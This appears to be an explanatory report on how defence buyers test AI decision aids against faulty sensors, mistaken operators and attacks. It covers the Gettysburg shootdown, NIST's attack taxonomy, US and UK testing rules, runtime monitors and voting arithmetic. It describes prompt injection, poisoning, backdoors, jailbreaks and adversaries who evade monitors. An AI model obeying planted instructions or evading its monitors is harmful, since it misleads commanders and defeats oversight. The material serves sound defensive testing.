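# How defence buyers test AI decision support against wrong sensors, mistaken experts and hostile inputs

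## The question a defence buyer asks, and the terms needed to answer it

A decision-support system is software that combines several sources into a warning, a classification or a recommended action for a person who then decides. Armed forces use such systems to sort approaching aircraft into friendly and hostile, to rank targets, and to search or summarise intelligence documents. A vendor can show how well the software works when its inputs are right. The buyer also has to find out whether the recommendation stays useful when an input is wrong and, if it does not, whether the people relying on it can tell in time.

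A source is anything that gives the system a report, including sensors, databases, documents, other models and human experts. Fusion is the step that combines those reports into one estimate or decision. Corruption is any difference between a report and what a correct report would have contained, whether the cause is a fault, an honest mistake or an attack. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), part of a study for the US Air Force, has a similarly broad definition of "AI corruption", which covers "deliberate or unintentional manipulation" of data, hardware or software. Its examples range from a server break-in to heavy rain in front of a sensor.

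### One aircraft, three sources

Suppose a warship carries a decision aid that draws on three sources. The radar measures the position and speed of whatever reflects its pulses. The identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment sends a coded query, which a friendly aircraft's transponder answers automatically. An operator enters what he has heard over the radio about which friendly aircraft are still flying.

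At night the radar picks up an object 30 kilometres away, closing at 250 metres a second, which gives the commander about two minutes to respond. The software opens a track, which is a running record of one object's position and movement. An IFF query gets no answer. The operator has already entered that the last friendly aircraft has landed. Fusion now has three pieces of evidence suggesting that the object is hostile, and the aid displays it as a probable anti-ship missile and recommends engaging it.

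A wrong report can enter this chain at five points:

1. The radar may misplace the object, or pick it up late because something blocks part of its view.
2. IFF silence is ambiguous. An enemy missile has no transponder, but a friendly jet's transponder may have failed, or the ship's own receiver may have, or the software may have attached the reply to a different track.
3. The operator may have misheard, or may be repeating something that was true ten minutes ago.
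4. Fusion may merge two objects into one, or rely on a classifier whose training data never included this situation.
5. The commander may misread the display. If the operator tells him aloud that everyone has landed and the aid then shows "hostile", he may count two confirmations, although the aid's answer already contains the operator's report.

Much of this chain failed aboard the cruiser USS Gettysburg in the Red Sea in December 2024. Her crew mistook an F/A-18 Super Hornet returning to its carrier for a Houthi anti-ship missile and shot it down. A second missile they fired passed one or two plane lengths behind another jet. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* draws on the Navy's investigation, which found that the ship's IFF had been failing intermittently, sometimes showing stale returns, and that the crew on watch did not know it was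 not working. Link 16, the data link over which ships and aircraft exchange positions, kept dropping out. The ship had reduced her radar coverage so that a helicopter could land, and the early-warning aircraft overhead had radar problems of its own.

According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), observers on Gettysburg also wrongly believed that all friendly aircraft were back aboard, and the two jets were labelled "unknown" instead of "friendly". Neither account traces the error to a machine-learning component, and the investigators held the commanding officer responsible because they judged his decision wrong given all the information available to him. The case is still a fair model for a buyer of newer software, which would rely on the same kinds of source and inherit their failures.

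### Fault, honest mistake and attack

Gettysburg's IFF trouble was a fault, because equipment stopped working as designed and nobody meant it to. The belief that every aircraft had landed was an honest mistake. An attack needs somebody who wants the report to be wrong. Some made-up numbers show why one test will not cover all three, even though each can put the same wrong entry on a display.

Say the IFF gets no answer from a friendly aircraft once in 100 attempts, and the operator's list of airborne aircraft is wrong once in 50. If these failures are independent, they coincide on one friendly track in 5,000, and a tester could reasonably call the combination rare. Now let an enemy jam the IFF reply and imitate the radio call that reports the last landing. He gets the combination whenever he wants it, and the figure of one in 5,000 tells the buyer nothing about how often that will be. (Independence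 is a shaky assumption even without an enemy. On Gettysburg the IFF, data-link and radar problems all fell in the same period.)

An enemy also chooses when to attack. A random fault will only occasionally occur in the minutes when a landing helicopter restricts the radar, but an enemy who has watched the ship can wait for those minutes. The January 2024 drone attack on Tower 22, an American outpost in Jordan, shows how hard it can be to tell coincidence from planning. Preliminary reports suggested that the defenders may have mistaken the enemy drone for an American one returning to base (Baldor and Madhani, 2024, *Drone that killed US troops may have been mistaken for friendly*). The timing could have been a coincidence, or the enemy could have learned when American drones return, in which case they could cause the same confusion again at will.

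Attackers also choose their inputs. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) set out the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) taxonomy of attacks, published as AI 100-2. They describe attackers who search for a small change to an input that will make a classifier put it in the wrong category. In one experiment, researchers defeated a road-sign classifier by putting black and white stickers on the signs. A tester who splashed dirt on the signs at random would be very unlikely to find the right arrangement.

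Random trials work even less well against backdoors. A backdoor is a hidden response that an attacker plants during training and later activates with a trigger, such as a painted mark. The National Academies consider testing against every possible trigger intractable. For backdoors that degrade performance in general, they advise testers to simulate the attack and check whether a separate monitor detects the failure.

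Attackers can use simple methods, which a test built only around sophisticated mathematical attacks could miss. Vassilev and colleagues recount a study in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that a commercial detector of fraudulent web pages had marked as uncertain. The researchers found 100 adversarial examples, in which the attackers had mostly cropped, masked or blurred their images.

### The forms that corruption takes

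Corruption can be sorted by its cause or by its effect on the report, and a fault and an attack can have the same effect. The simplest effect is a reversed yes-or-no answer, such as a friend taken for a foe. In March 2026 three American F-15E jets went down over Kuwait in what US Central Command called an apparent friendly-fire incident, according to NDTV's *From Aircraft To Lives*. Israel National News' *American F-15s were shot down due to mistaken identification* summarises a Wall Street Journal account that a Kuwaiti F/A-18 had fired on them by mistake. Tower 22 may have been the reverse error, with a foe taken for a friend.

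The examples below without a named source or ship are illustrations.

| Form | What changes | Military example |
|---|---|---|
| Binary inversion | A source reports the opposite of a yes-or-no truth | A Kuwaiti F/A-18 fires on three American F-15s, as Israel National News reported |
| Continuous bias | A constant or slowly growing amount shifts a numerical report | A radar antenna sits one degree out of line, which misplaces an aircraft 100 km away by about 1.7 km |
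| Random noise | Reports scatter around the true value | Heavy rain or fog distorts a sensor's input, an example from the National Academies |
| Missing data | A report does not arrive, or arrives too late to use | Link 16 went down for about three hours on the evening of the Gettysburg shootdown, according to Air Force Times |
| Replayed data | An old report arrives as though it were new | An enemy records a friendly aircraft's identification reply and transmits it from a drone, against equipment whose codes do not change with time |
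| Invented objects | A source reports something that does not exist | A jammer returns delayed copies of a radar's pulses, and aircraft appear on the screen where there are none |
| Injected text (prompt injection) | Material that a language model reads contains words that the model treats as an instruction | A planted document tells an intelligence assistant to leave one unit out of its summary |
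| Poisoned training data | Somebody tampers with the data from which a model learns or retrieves facts | An enemy seeds a public image collection so that a launcher with a certain painted patch counts as a lorry |

One form of bad input can turn into another. A missing IFF reply is only a gap in the data, but if the fusion rule treats it as "not friendly", the gap becomes a binary inversion, and a cable fault has the same effect as a deliberately false input. Poisoning can start with a biased sensor. Vassilev and colleagues describe attack detectors in industrial plants whose operators retrain them on recent readings because the normal signals drift. An attacker can imitate a corrupted sensor's signals during retraining so that the detector later classifies a real attack as normal. Any military system that learns from data collected in the field is open to the same kind of attack, and the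 National Academies treat this as an inherent trade-off of retraining on operational data.

### What a complete threat model states

To test the claim that a system tolerates a corrupted sensor, a buyer needs a threat model. This is a set of assumptions that must state which sources may be corrupt, in what way, by how much, when, and what any attacker knows about the system.

The first term is the number of corrupted sources, which is easy to undercount. A diagram may show IFF equipment on six ships as six sources. But after the Gettysburg shootdown, a Navy officer told reporters, including The War Zone, that the interoperability problem with IFF was "not just a cruiser issue" and ran across the board. One software defect can therefore corrupt the same source on every ship at once, so it makes sense to count shared causes.

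The size of the change is how far off a report may be. For a radar bearing, it is a number of degrees; for a yes-or-no report, the share of answers that are reversed; and for training data, the fraction of records an attacker controls. The worst case is a Byzantine source, which may send any report, including the most harmful one.

Timing covers when the corruption starts, how long it lasts, and whether it starts by chance or at a moment an enemy chooses. It also covers the stage of the system's life at which the corruption occurs. NIST's taxonomy separates attacks during training, which it groups as poisoning, from attacks on a system already in use. Attacks on a system in use include evasion, where the attacker alters the input, and indirect prompt injection, where a third party plants text in material that a language model will read.

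For the attacker's access and knowledge NIST supplies the standard categories. Vassilev and colleagues list what an attacker might control: training data, the model itself, the inputs it receives in use, its source code, or merely the ability to submit queries and see the answers. For generative systems they add control of outside resources such as documents and web pages. On knowledge they distinguish three levels:

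- In a white-box attack the attacker knows everything about the system, including its training data and design.
- In a black-box attack he knows little or nothing, and may only be able to submit queries.
- A grey-box attack lies between, for instance when he knows the model's design but not its learned parameters.

Experts disagree about how much access to assume an attacker has. The National Academies found that attacks requiring unimpeded access to a model are unlikely to be practical against Air Force systems with ordinary protections. In the same chapter, however, they acknowledge that an attack developed on an accessible model may transfer to a protected one. Vassilev and colleagues add that recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. An enemy will rarely be able to query a warship's combat system that many times, but may be able to do so with a commercial component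 inside it. The Academies' finding looks sound for a model that a force builds and guards itself, but much weaker for one that anybody can buy or download.

The last parameter is whether the attacker adapts to the defence. Testers often run a library of known attacks against a new safeguard, which shows only that those attacks fail. Vassilev and colleagues report that one research team designed attacks for particular defences and got past 13 of them, and that Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial examples. Buyers should treat a vendor's results from a fixed attack library as evidence only about an enemy who does not adapt.

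The taxonomy also sorts attacks by goal. An availability attack prevents timely use of the system, an integrity attack makes it produce the output the attacker wants, and a privacy attack extracts information. For generative systems, the taxonomy adds misuse, which covers attempts to get round the owner's restrictions. Integrity is the main concern for a fused recommendation, but availability also matters because a recommendation that arrives too late to act on is useless.

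AI 100-2 leaves out flaws that cause failures without an adversary, so a contract that uses it needs a separate list for faults and honest mistakes. The March 2025 edition from Vassilev and colleagues is current, but NIST has since noted an error on the page where the index of attack identifiers begins. A buyer who quotes an identifier should check it against that notice.

For the shipboard aid, a complete threat model might read as follows. One of the three sources is corrupt. The enemy can suppress IFF replies for up to 60 seconds, whenever he chooses. He can listen and transmit but cannot enter the ship's network. He knows from published material how the aid weighs its sources, and he changes his method if the first attempt fails. A tester could start work with this threat model, though how to choose one for a given deployment is a separate problem.

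### What counts as failing safely

Testers use a threat model to decide what to vary, but the buyer must still decide which results are acceptable. The usual aim is graceful degradation, which means that performance falls gradually and visibly as corruption grows, with a safe fallback. The National Academies use the phrase to explain robustness, which they define as meeting mission requirements despite variations in the environment. However, a system can meet its requirements without degrading gracefully. For example, an aid might correctly identify 95% of tracks while up to a fifth of IFF replies are missing, but only 40% once a quarter are missing. It would meet a requirement set at one fifth and still degrade badly. A single pass-or-fail test at that level would miss the drop, so the tester needs results at several levels of corruption, including some beyond what the buyer expects.

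Gettysburg lacked visibility. Her IFF had been failing for weeks, but the people on watch that night believed it was working. A display that marked the IFF as unreliable would have shown them how little an unanswered query meant, even though it would not have repaired the system.

A fallback might be a simpler rule, a return to unfused radar tracks, or runtime assurance, in which a monitor switches from a high-performing but unreliable model to a simpler, dependable one. Whether the fallback is safe depends on the mission. If an aid withholds its recommendation whenever sources conflict, its users will shoot down fewer friendly jets but let more drones through. The National Academies describe this trade-off with two measures: precision, the share of flagged objects that really are targets, and recall, the share of real targets that the system flags. A system that fixes targets for weapons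 may need high precision even if that lowers recall, while surveillance may need the reverse. A ship under missile attack needs both, so before testing begins its buyer has to state how much of one to give up for the other.

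## What procurement rules and contracts require

Department-wide rules in the United States and Britain partly determine a defence programme's threat model and acceptance test, because they require some tests with wrong or hostile inputs. But they mostly don't set the numbers. An American tester has to try data poisoning, for example, but the rule does not specify how much poisoned data the system must withstand, so the programme has to put that figure in its own requirements and contract.

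The rules also differ in how binding they are. In an official manual, "must" creates a duty, while "may" and "should" leave the programme a choice. A vendor can ignore a guidebook's advice unless the contract requires the vendor to follow it.

### Binding rules for US testers

The most detailed binding text is the US Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), in effect since 9 December 2024. It governs operational testing, which shows whether a system works for real users in realistic conditions, and live fire testing, which examines whether a system survives attack and, if it is a weapon, how lethal it is.

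The strictest requirements on hostile inputs are for live fire testing, which must include data poisoning, evasion, interrogation and extraction. Testers must also consider other ways to attack the system through its data, model and sensors, which would include jamming an IFF reply. The manual's glossary defines some of these terms poorly. For example, it defines extraction as retrieving information from data with AI techniques, which is an ordinary task, not an attack. A programme would do better to use NIST's attack categories and specify which ones it means.

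The US Department of Defense manual addresses faults and honest mistakes through its requirements for test data. It requires an independent dataset that shares no examples with the training data and that the developers never see, so they cannot tune the model to pass the test. The dataset must "allow for the potential for spurious or erroneous inputs" and contain situations unlike those in training. For the shipboard aid, that could mean recordings in which a friendly aircraft's transponder fails or the operator's list of airborne aircraft is out of date. But a dataset with only one bad record in 10,000 would arguably meet the requirement on erroneous inputs.

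Under the manual, testing of the model on its own "may" include performance under adversarial attack, but this is optional. Once the model is part of a larger system, testers must evaluate how it interacts with the other components and with its operators, and what would follow from its errors and vulnerabilities. Giving priority to system tests is sensible for a fused recommendation, but a programme that skips the optional tests will find it harder to locate the cause when the whole system fails.

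Two other duties come close to requiring graceful degradation. Test plans must include cases that push the system outside its expected limits, such as accidental and malicious data poisoning. Operational testers must also gather evidence on whether users can predict what the system will do outside its normal operating range, and whether they notice and react when it behaves unexpectedly. The watch on Gettysburg did not know that their IFF was failing, which shows why that evidence is worth having.

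The largest gap concerns language models. The US Department of Defense manual does not apply to generative AI or to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, because test procedures for them are not yet mature. An assistant that summarises intelligence reports therefore falls outside it, and the buyer has to write the prompt-injection test himself. (Oddly, the manual does list hallucinations, which are a generative model's fabrications, among the conditions that test plans must allow for.)

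US Department of Defense (DoD) Directive 3000.09, a separate binding text, covers weapons. The department's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) reproduces the directive's testing rules. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Senior officials must approve such a weapon before formal development and again before fielding. The weapon's AI must be rigorously tested to confirm that it is "robust according to design requirements".

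Because of those last four words, a system could pass this test and still fail every time an IFF reply is missing, if its design requirements do not mention missing replies. An aid that only makes recommendations is not an autonomous weapon under the directive's definition, but the directive may still apply if the aid is part of a semi-autonomous weapon, which engages only targets an operator has selected.

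### What Congress added in December 2025

The US Congress has since required the Secretary of Defense to adopt a department-wide AI security policy. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), part of the annual defence authorisation act, gave him 180 days from 18 December 2025, until 16 June 2026, to put it into effect. The policy must cover prompt injection, tampering with models, supply-chain attacks and jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's restrictions. It must also set standards for testing and monitoring, so that systems resist "corruption and unauthorized manipulation". These requirements could fill part of the gap that the manual leaves for language models.

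The Secretary also had to review the department's AI security practices and report to the two Armed Services Committees by 31 August 2026, identifying gaps in its protection. Both deadlines have passed, but the act is not evidence that the policy or the report was completed. Buyers should obtain either document before relying on it and check that it covers the system in question.

The US Congress's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) requires a security framework for contractors, covering poisoned data in the supply chain, hostile tampering, continuous monitoring and incident reporting. The Secretary of Defense must then amend the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement, the rulebook for the department's contracts, or take similar action to make contractors follow the framework. The section sets no deadline for either step and requires only a progress report to Congress within 180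 days. Until the department acts, section 1513 places no direct duty on vendors, so buyers who want these protections have to write them into their own contracts.

Both sections are mainly about attackers. They would do little for a ship with a broken transponder or a mistaken operator.

### What Britain requires

British rules cover a wider range of software. The UK Ministry of Defence's *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024) explicitly covers decision support, including tools that develop courses of action, allocate tasks or plan logistics. It also covers large language models, and the ministry warns that their believable but wrong answers may lead operators to make poor decisions. The ministry calls Part 1 its principal policy framework for adopting AI safely and responsibly.

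Much in JSP 936 depends on the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions for which the developers designed the system. The programme must show that the AI meets its performance targets within those conditions, including at their boundaries and in realistic edge cases, and that it exhibits "safe behaviours" outside them. The programme must also define and demonstrate an appropriate response to unintended but reasonably foreseeable inputs.

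This gives a vendor a reason to prefer a narrow ODD. If the ODD for the shipboard aid includes gaps of up to 60 seconds in IFF replies, the vendor has to show that the aid still identifies aircraft well enough during a gap. If the ODD assumes that IFF always works, the vendor might only have to show that the aid withholds its recommendation during a gap. Withholding it may be safe in the ministry's sense, but it does not help a commander who has two minutes to decide. The buyer should therefore write the expected faults and jamming into the ODD before agreeing on performance targets.

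JSP 936 also requires programmes to analyse failure modes, including failures that spread between connected systems. They must carry out a hazard analysis. If the system uses machine learning, that analysis "should" cover failures in the data, but this is not compulsory. Programmes must also analyse security threats and tell the official who owns the risk about any known vulnerability that remains.

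When software advises an operator, the UK Ministry of Defence recommends but does not require identifying the alternative sources of information and where they come from, so that the ministry can judge how strongly the advice will influence the operator. This is one of the most useful provisions for a decision aid. On the ship, it could expose the double counting that occurs when the operator's spoken report and the aid's answer rest on the same mistaken entry. Making it compulsory in a contract would cost little.

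The British duties are also flexible because they refer to "reasonable" threats and failure modes, which leaves room for argument about whether they cover a rare combination of faults. A programme that cannot comply with a requirement may depart from it if it assesses and manages the added risk. The ministry put its ethical risk assessment toolkit in Part 2, which is not currently available to the public, according to *Supporting Resources*, a page accompanying a discussion tool for AI project teams. Suppliers have to ask their contact in the ministry or its research laboratory for access.

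### Two meanings of robustness

American and British rules both call for robust AI, but engineers use the word in more than one way. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), which advises government test teams, distinguishes two meanings. A model may be robust because small changes in its input barely affect its output, or because its worst performance is still acceptable.

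Suppose a tester shifts every radar bearing by a tenth of a degree, and the aid's classification changes on only one track in 1,000, so the aid is insensitive to small bearing errors. The tester then deletes the IFF replies of friendly aircraft, and the aid labels 30% of them hostile. Its worst case is unacceptable, and more tests with small bearing shifts would not have revealed that.

A model's score can also change without affecting the aid's recommendation. If the aid recommends an engagement only when the score for "hostile" is above 0.9, the recommendation stays the same while the score swings between 0.55 and 0.75 as the bearing shifts. A contract that requires "robustness" without saying whether the score or the recommendation must be stable lets the vendor choose the easier test.

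Worst cases can also be hard to find. According to the US Department of Defense guidebook, conventional test designs assume that performance changes smoothly between the conditions tested, but with machine-learning models it often doesn't. The guidebook recommends adversarial searches, in which each result guides the choice of the next test. Automated search tools need a simulation that the department has accredited, so the buyer has to plan for one early.

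A system may not be robust even if its model is robust in both senses. The guidebook defines a system as robust to the extent that it avoids unacceptable performance across the whole mission. A model's worst errors may occur in situations that rarely arise in operations, where the risk is tolerable, or just when the mission depends on the model. Interactions between components can also cause failures. For example, if the tracking software attaches a reply to the wrong aircraft, the aid's classifier might give the wrong answer even if it is perfectly stable, and a test of the classifier alone would miss this.

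A brittle model can also sit inside a robust system if another part catches its errors.

### Runtime assurance

The usual design for catching such errors is runtime assurance, which adds a monitor and a simpler fallback model to the main model. The monitor (a "decision module" in the US Department of Defense guidebook) checks in real time whether the main model is reliable on the current input. If not, the system uses the fallback's answer.

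The guidebook suggests four questions for the monitor:

- Is the system in a state that was rare or unknown during training?
- Does the input lie outside the range of the examples used to develop the model?
- Does the output lie outside the range that developers observed?
- Would a very small change in this input alter the output?

These would probably catch an impossible speed or a garbled image, but they are weaker against a false report that looks ordinary. A replayed IFF reply has the same form as a genuine one, and the system's training data may include thousands like it. To catch a replayed reply, the monitor would have to compare sources, for instance by checking whether the aircraft's reported position fits its radar track.

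Suppose, hypothetically, that a main model is right on 40% of corrupted inputs. A monitor flags 80% of all corrupted inputs and sends them to a fallback, which is right on 85% of those it receives. The fallback contributes 0.80 × 0.85 = 0.68 and the main model contributes 0.20 × 0.40 = 0.08, so the system is right on 76% of corrupted inputs, compared with 40% without the monitor.

There is a small cost when nothing is wrong. If the main model is right on 95% of clean inputs but the monitor mistakenly switches away from it 5% of the time, the system scores 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.85 = 94.5%. The monitor gains 36 percentage points on corrupted inputs and loses half a point on clean ones. It therefore improves average accuracy once more than about one input in 73 is corrupted. (The average treats all errors alike, which a commander would not.)

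These results assume that whether the monitor flags an input is independent of whether either model would get it right. That is doubtful in practice, because an input that looks normal enough to fool the main model may also fool the monitor. The table shows how the results vary with this and other assumptions.

| Situation | Calculation | System is right |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupted inputs, original assumptions | 0.80 × 0.85 + 0.20 × 0.40 | 76% |
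| The main model is wrong on every corrupted input that the monitor misses | 0.80 × 0.85 + 0.20 × 0 | 68% |
| The fallback uses the same corrupted source and is right only half the time | 0.80 × 0.50 + 0.20 × 0.40 | 48% |
| An enemy learns to avoid the monitor, which now flags only 20% | 0.20 × 0.85 + 0.80 × 0.40 | 49% |
| Clean inputs, original assumptions | 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.85 | 94.5% |
| An enemy makes the monitor switch on every otherwise clean input | 1.00 × 0.85 | 85% |

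A shared source does slightly more damage than an enemy who can usually evade the monitor, so a buyer should ask which sources the fallback uses before asking how accurate it is. In the last row, the enemy attacks differently, by keeping the system on its weaker fallback without ever deceiving the main model.

The US Department of Defense guidebook gives testers six things to verify:

1. The monitor can reliably tell, in real time, when the main model is and is not dependable.
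2. Switching to the fallback and back again is timely, effective and reliable.
3. The fallback performs the mission adequately in the cases it actually receives.
4. The interaction between the parts does not produce harmful new behaviour.
5. If a person serves as the fallback, his attention, fatigue, response time and biases do not cause problems in the way the force intends to use the system.
6. The whole arrangement works with the power and cooling available.

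For the third item, testers should score the fallback only on the tracks that the monitor flags. These tend to be the difficult ones, so a fallback that is right on 85% of all recorded tracks may do much worse on them.

The fifth item may be the hardest for a decision aid, because the fallback is often a commander who must return to the raw radar picture, perhaps after relying on the aid for hours. A warning that arrives 20 seconds before he must decide is of little use.

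A flight-test case in the US Department of Defense guidebook on autonomous systems shows that switching between software and human control can itself be dangerous. Before flying an uncrewed aircraft controlled by a neural network, a team searched systematically for unsafe commands and what could cause them. The programme had already completed its mandatory airworthiness and safety processes, but the team found another 50 safety-critical issues, which led to 49 changes in the flight-test procedures. Some handovers between the software and the human were ambiguous, and the manoeuvre meant to return the aircraft safely to human control might not have been safe. This is one case, and an aircraft in flight differs from a display on a ship, but it is good evidence that completing the required process does not prove that a fallback works.

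That guidebook excludes "human decision aids that do not physically act", so a vendor of such an aid need not follow it, but a buyer can still borrow from it. It recommends testing models with failed sensors and adversarial attacks, and gives testers an interface for changing sensor readings or injecting software faults. It also acknowledges that it is hard to define the boundary of safe behaviour and check it in real time.

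### Contract terms that make testing possible

Testers need the vendor's cooperation for most of these tests. They have to see the training data, feed false messages to the software and trace a wrong answer back to its cause. If the contract does not provide for this, the vendor can refuse or charge extra.

The US Department of Defense manual requires the programme manager to secure access to the training data and trained models, along with the associated rights. Test organisations help shape the contract, which should give them enough detail to evaluate the developer's own performance results. With access to the training data, testers can look for poisoning, wrong labels and missing situations. If the data contains no friendly aircraft with a failed transponder, for example, they can start by testing that case.

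The US Department of Defense AI guidebook notes that many military systems have to work in very rare events, for which a dataset statistically representative of everyday operations can be counterproductive. Developers may represent these events with synthetic data, which they often regard as valuable property. The contract therefore has to cover synthetic data as well as recordings. It should also require a data card, a short document that describes the data's sources, processing and known limitations.

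A decision aid can make a correct recommendation for a bad reason. For example, it might identify a jet as friendly only because its flight path resembles one in the training data, ignoring the jet's identification friend or foe (IFF) reply. Diagnostic instrumentation inside the software would show this, and the tester could then predict that the aid will fail when a friendly jet takes another route.

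It also helps to assign blame. The US Department of Defense AI guidebook lists five possible causes of poor performance:

- unrepresentative data
- a flawed decision algorithm
- inaccurate information fed to that algorithm
- poor integration into the wider system
- problems between the human and the machine

Only inaccurate information is corruption in the sense used here, but all five can put the same wrong label on the screen. Without a record of what each component received and produced, the vendor and the sensor's maker can blame each other.

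Instruments add weight and use space and power, and adding them late is expensive, so the buyer should specify them at the start. The buyer should also decide whether to keep them after fielding. According to the guidebook, there is great value in keeping them for the life of the system. If a person is part of the fallback, the contract may also need to provide for measuring that person under heavy workload and stress.

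The US Department of Defense manual lists software emulations and interface control documents among the items a contract should secure. An emulation lets testers run the software away from its normal hardware, and an interface control document describes how components exchange messages. With both, testers can insert a stale identification friend or foe (IFF) reply or a slowly drifting bearing without using a real ship. The manual gives these items less prominence than training data, but they may matter more for testing with corrupted inputs.

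**Intellectual property.** Vendors have legitimate reasons to protect their models and methods, and demanding full access may drive good suppliers away or raise the price. The US Department of Defense AI guidebook suggests inviting bids with different levels of disclosure. In an invented example, one bid costs $10 million with full access and another costs $8 million with the model closed. If closed-box testing would add $3 million and six months, the second bid would cost $11 million in total. Testers can supply real figures before negotiations begin.

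A contract can also reward the wrong behaviour. In an example from the AI guidebook, the developer of a chemical-agent detector earns more for catching a higher share of attacks. Training then penalises missed attacks so heavily that the detector may raise too many false alarms to be usable. Paying only for accuracy on clean data creates a similar problem, since the vendor gains nothing by making the aid cautious when a source looks wrong.

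A system that passed its tests may fail after its model, a sensor or a data feed changes. The US Department of Defense manual requires programmes to set criteria for when to retest a fielded system, and to plan to re-evaluate it as sensors, data and threats change. Directive 3000.09 requires suitable testing of any changes made to a weapon after its initial operational test, to confirm that they have not weakened critical safety features.

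The UK Ministry of Defence explicitly requires tests of retrained models to cover existing behaviour as well as new behaviour. One danger is catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses an ability when it learns something new. An update might raise the aid's overall accuracy from 93% to 95% while its accuracy on friendly aircraft without IFF replies falls from 88% to 70%. If the vendor reported only the overall figure, the update would look like an improvement. The contract should therefore require the vendor to repeat the corrupted-input tests after each significant update and report their results separately. It should also state who pays for these tests, or programme managers will be tempted to skip them.

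The AI guidebook cites a finding by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, that there was not yet any AI-specific guidance for acquiring major systems with embedded AI. *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that recent reforms have made British procurement faster but not necessarily suited to AI. It recommends, among other things, redesigned contracts and a larger market of trusted suppliers and assurance firms.

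### The dispute over speed

In May 2025 US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered deep cuts to the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which had issued Manual 5000.101 five months earlier, leaving it with 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader. In his memorandum, he described some of the office's work as redundant and a hindrance to fielding weapons quickly, and estimated that the cuts would save more than $300 million a year. Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, called the decision reckless and damaging to oversight.

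The department's AI acceleration strategy of January 2026 similarly treats slow adoption as a greater risk than imperfect systems. It provides for waivers of non-statutory requirements, including those for testing.

There are good reasons to deploy some systems quickly. The US Department of Defense autonomy guidebook describes a hypothetical system that commanders urgently want for a coming operation and that could save lives if deployed at once. However, testers have not tried it in some of the expected conditions, and it has already behaved in unintended ways several times. The guidebook treats the decision to deploy it as an open ethical problem. In section 1513, Congress also told the Secretary to weigh slower development and deployment against the security benefits of new requirements for contractors.

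Skipping a test does not always save time. The US Department of Defense AI guidebook recommends involving testers early because problems found late force a programme to change a mature design. If testers learn in the first month that the fallback shares a receiver with the main model, engineers can change a diagram, but after installation the navy may have to refit ships.

The critics seem to have the stronger case on independent testing. A vendor has good reason to find faults that would embarrass it in a demonstration, but much less reason to look for faults that appear only when another company's sensor fails. The manual's main protections depend on people outside the programme who withhold test data and judge the results. The director also approves exceptions for the systems his office oversees, and a smaller staff has less time to examine each request.

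The department can waive or rewrite its own manual more easily than Congress can change a statute. A signed contract gives the buyer some protection against such changes if it specifies the corrupted-input tests, the access needed to run them and the results that count as a pass. The vendor must then meet those terms even if the department later relaxes its rules.

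## Theory: a source that reports the opposite of the truth

A contract that sets a pass mark for corrupted inputs should take account of how much damage each kind of corruption can do. For binary inversion, a buyer can work this out with a little probability. (Numerical errors, such as a drifting bearing, need different mathematics.)

### Three sensors and a vote

Suppose three sensors each report whether an aircraft is hostile. Each is right 90% of the time, for friendly and hostile aircraft alike, and their errors are independent. The fusion rule is a simple majority, which is right if all three sensors are right or exactly two are:

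0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.729 + 0.243 = 0.972

Voting therefore cuts the error rate from 10% to 2.8%.

If one of the three sensors is corrupt, the other two are both right with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and they then outvote it whatever it reports. They disagree with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, and the corrupt sensor's report then decides the vote. Both are wrong with probability 0.01, and so is the majority. If the corrupt sensor is right with probability r, the majority is right with probability 0.81 + 0.18r.

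| Third sensor | r | Calculation | Majority is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.9 | 0.81 + 0.162 | 97.2% |
| Coin toss | 0.5 | 0.81 + 0.090 | 90.0% |
| Inverted | 0.1 | 0.81 + 0.018 | 82.8% |
| Always wrong | 0 | 0.81 + 0 | 81.0% |

If a sensor is right 90% of the time, inverting its reports still leaves it right 10% of the time, because the inversion also reverses the sensor's mistakes. An attacker would have to know the truth to make every report wrong.

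Replacing the third sensor with a coin toss makes the vote no better than one honest sensor. Replacing it with an inverted sensor makes the vote worse than that, with an error rate about six times that of three honest sensors. The majority is right only 17.2% of the time if two sensors are inverted, and 2.8% of the time if all three are.

### An inverted source still carries information

If the crew know which sensor is inverted, they can swap its answers, reading "hostile" as "friendly" and vice versa. The sensor is then right 90% of the time again, and the vote's accuracy returns to 97.2%.

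An inverted sensor does harm because the crew don't know which one it is. Suppose they know that exactly one of the three is inverted, but not which one. For a single aircraft, their best option is to follow the majority, which is right 82.8% of the time. Trusting one sensor picked at random would be right only 63.3% of the time. Learning which sensor to reverse would raise accuracy by 14.4 percentage points over following the majority.

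Some sources invert only part of the time. If a sensor reverses each report with probability a, it is right with probability

0.9(1 − a) + 0.1a = 0.9 − 0.8a

At a = 0.5 this comes to 0.5. The sensor is as likely to report "hostile" for a friendly aircraft as for a hostile one, so its report carries no information. The next table compares a plain majority vote with a rule that uses the known value of a to reverse the third sensor's report whenever a is above 0.5.

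| a | Third sensor is right | Plain majority is right | Majority with reversal is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 97.2% | 97.2% |
| 0.25 | 70% | 93.6% | 93.6% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| 0.75 | 30% | 86.4% | 93.6% |
| 1 | 10% | 82.8% | 97.2% |

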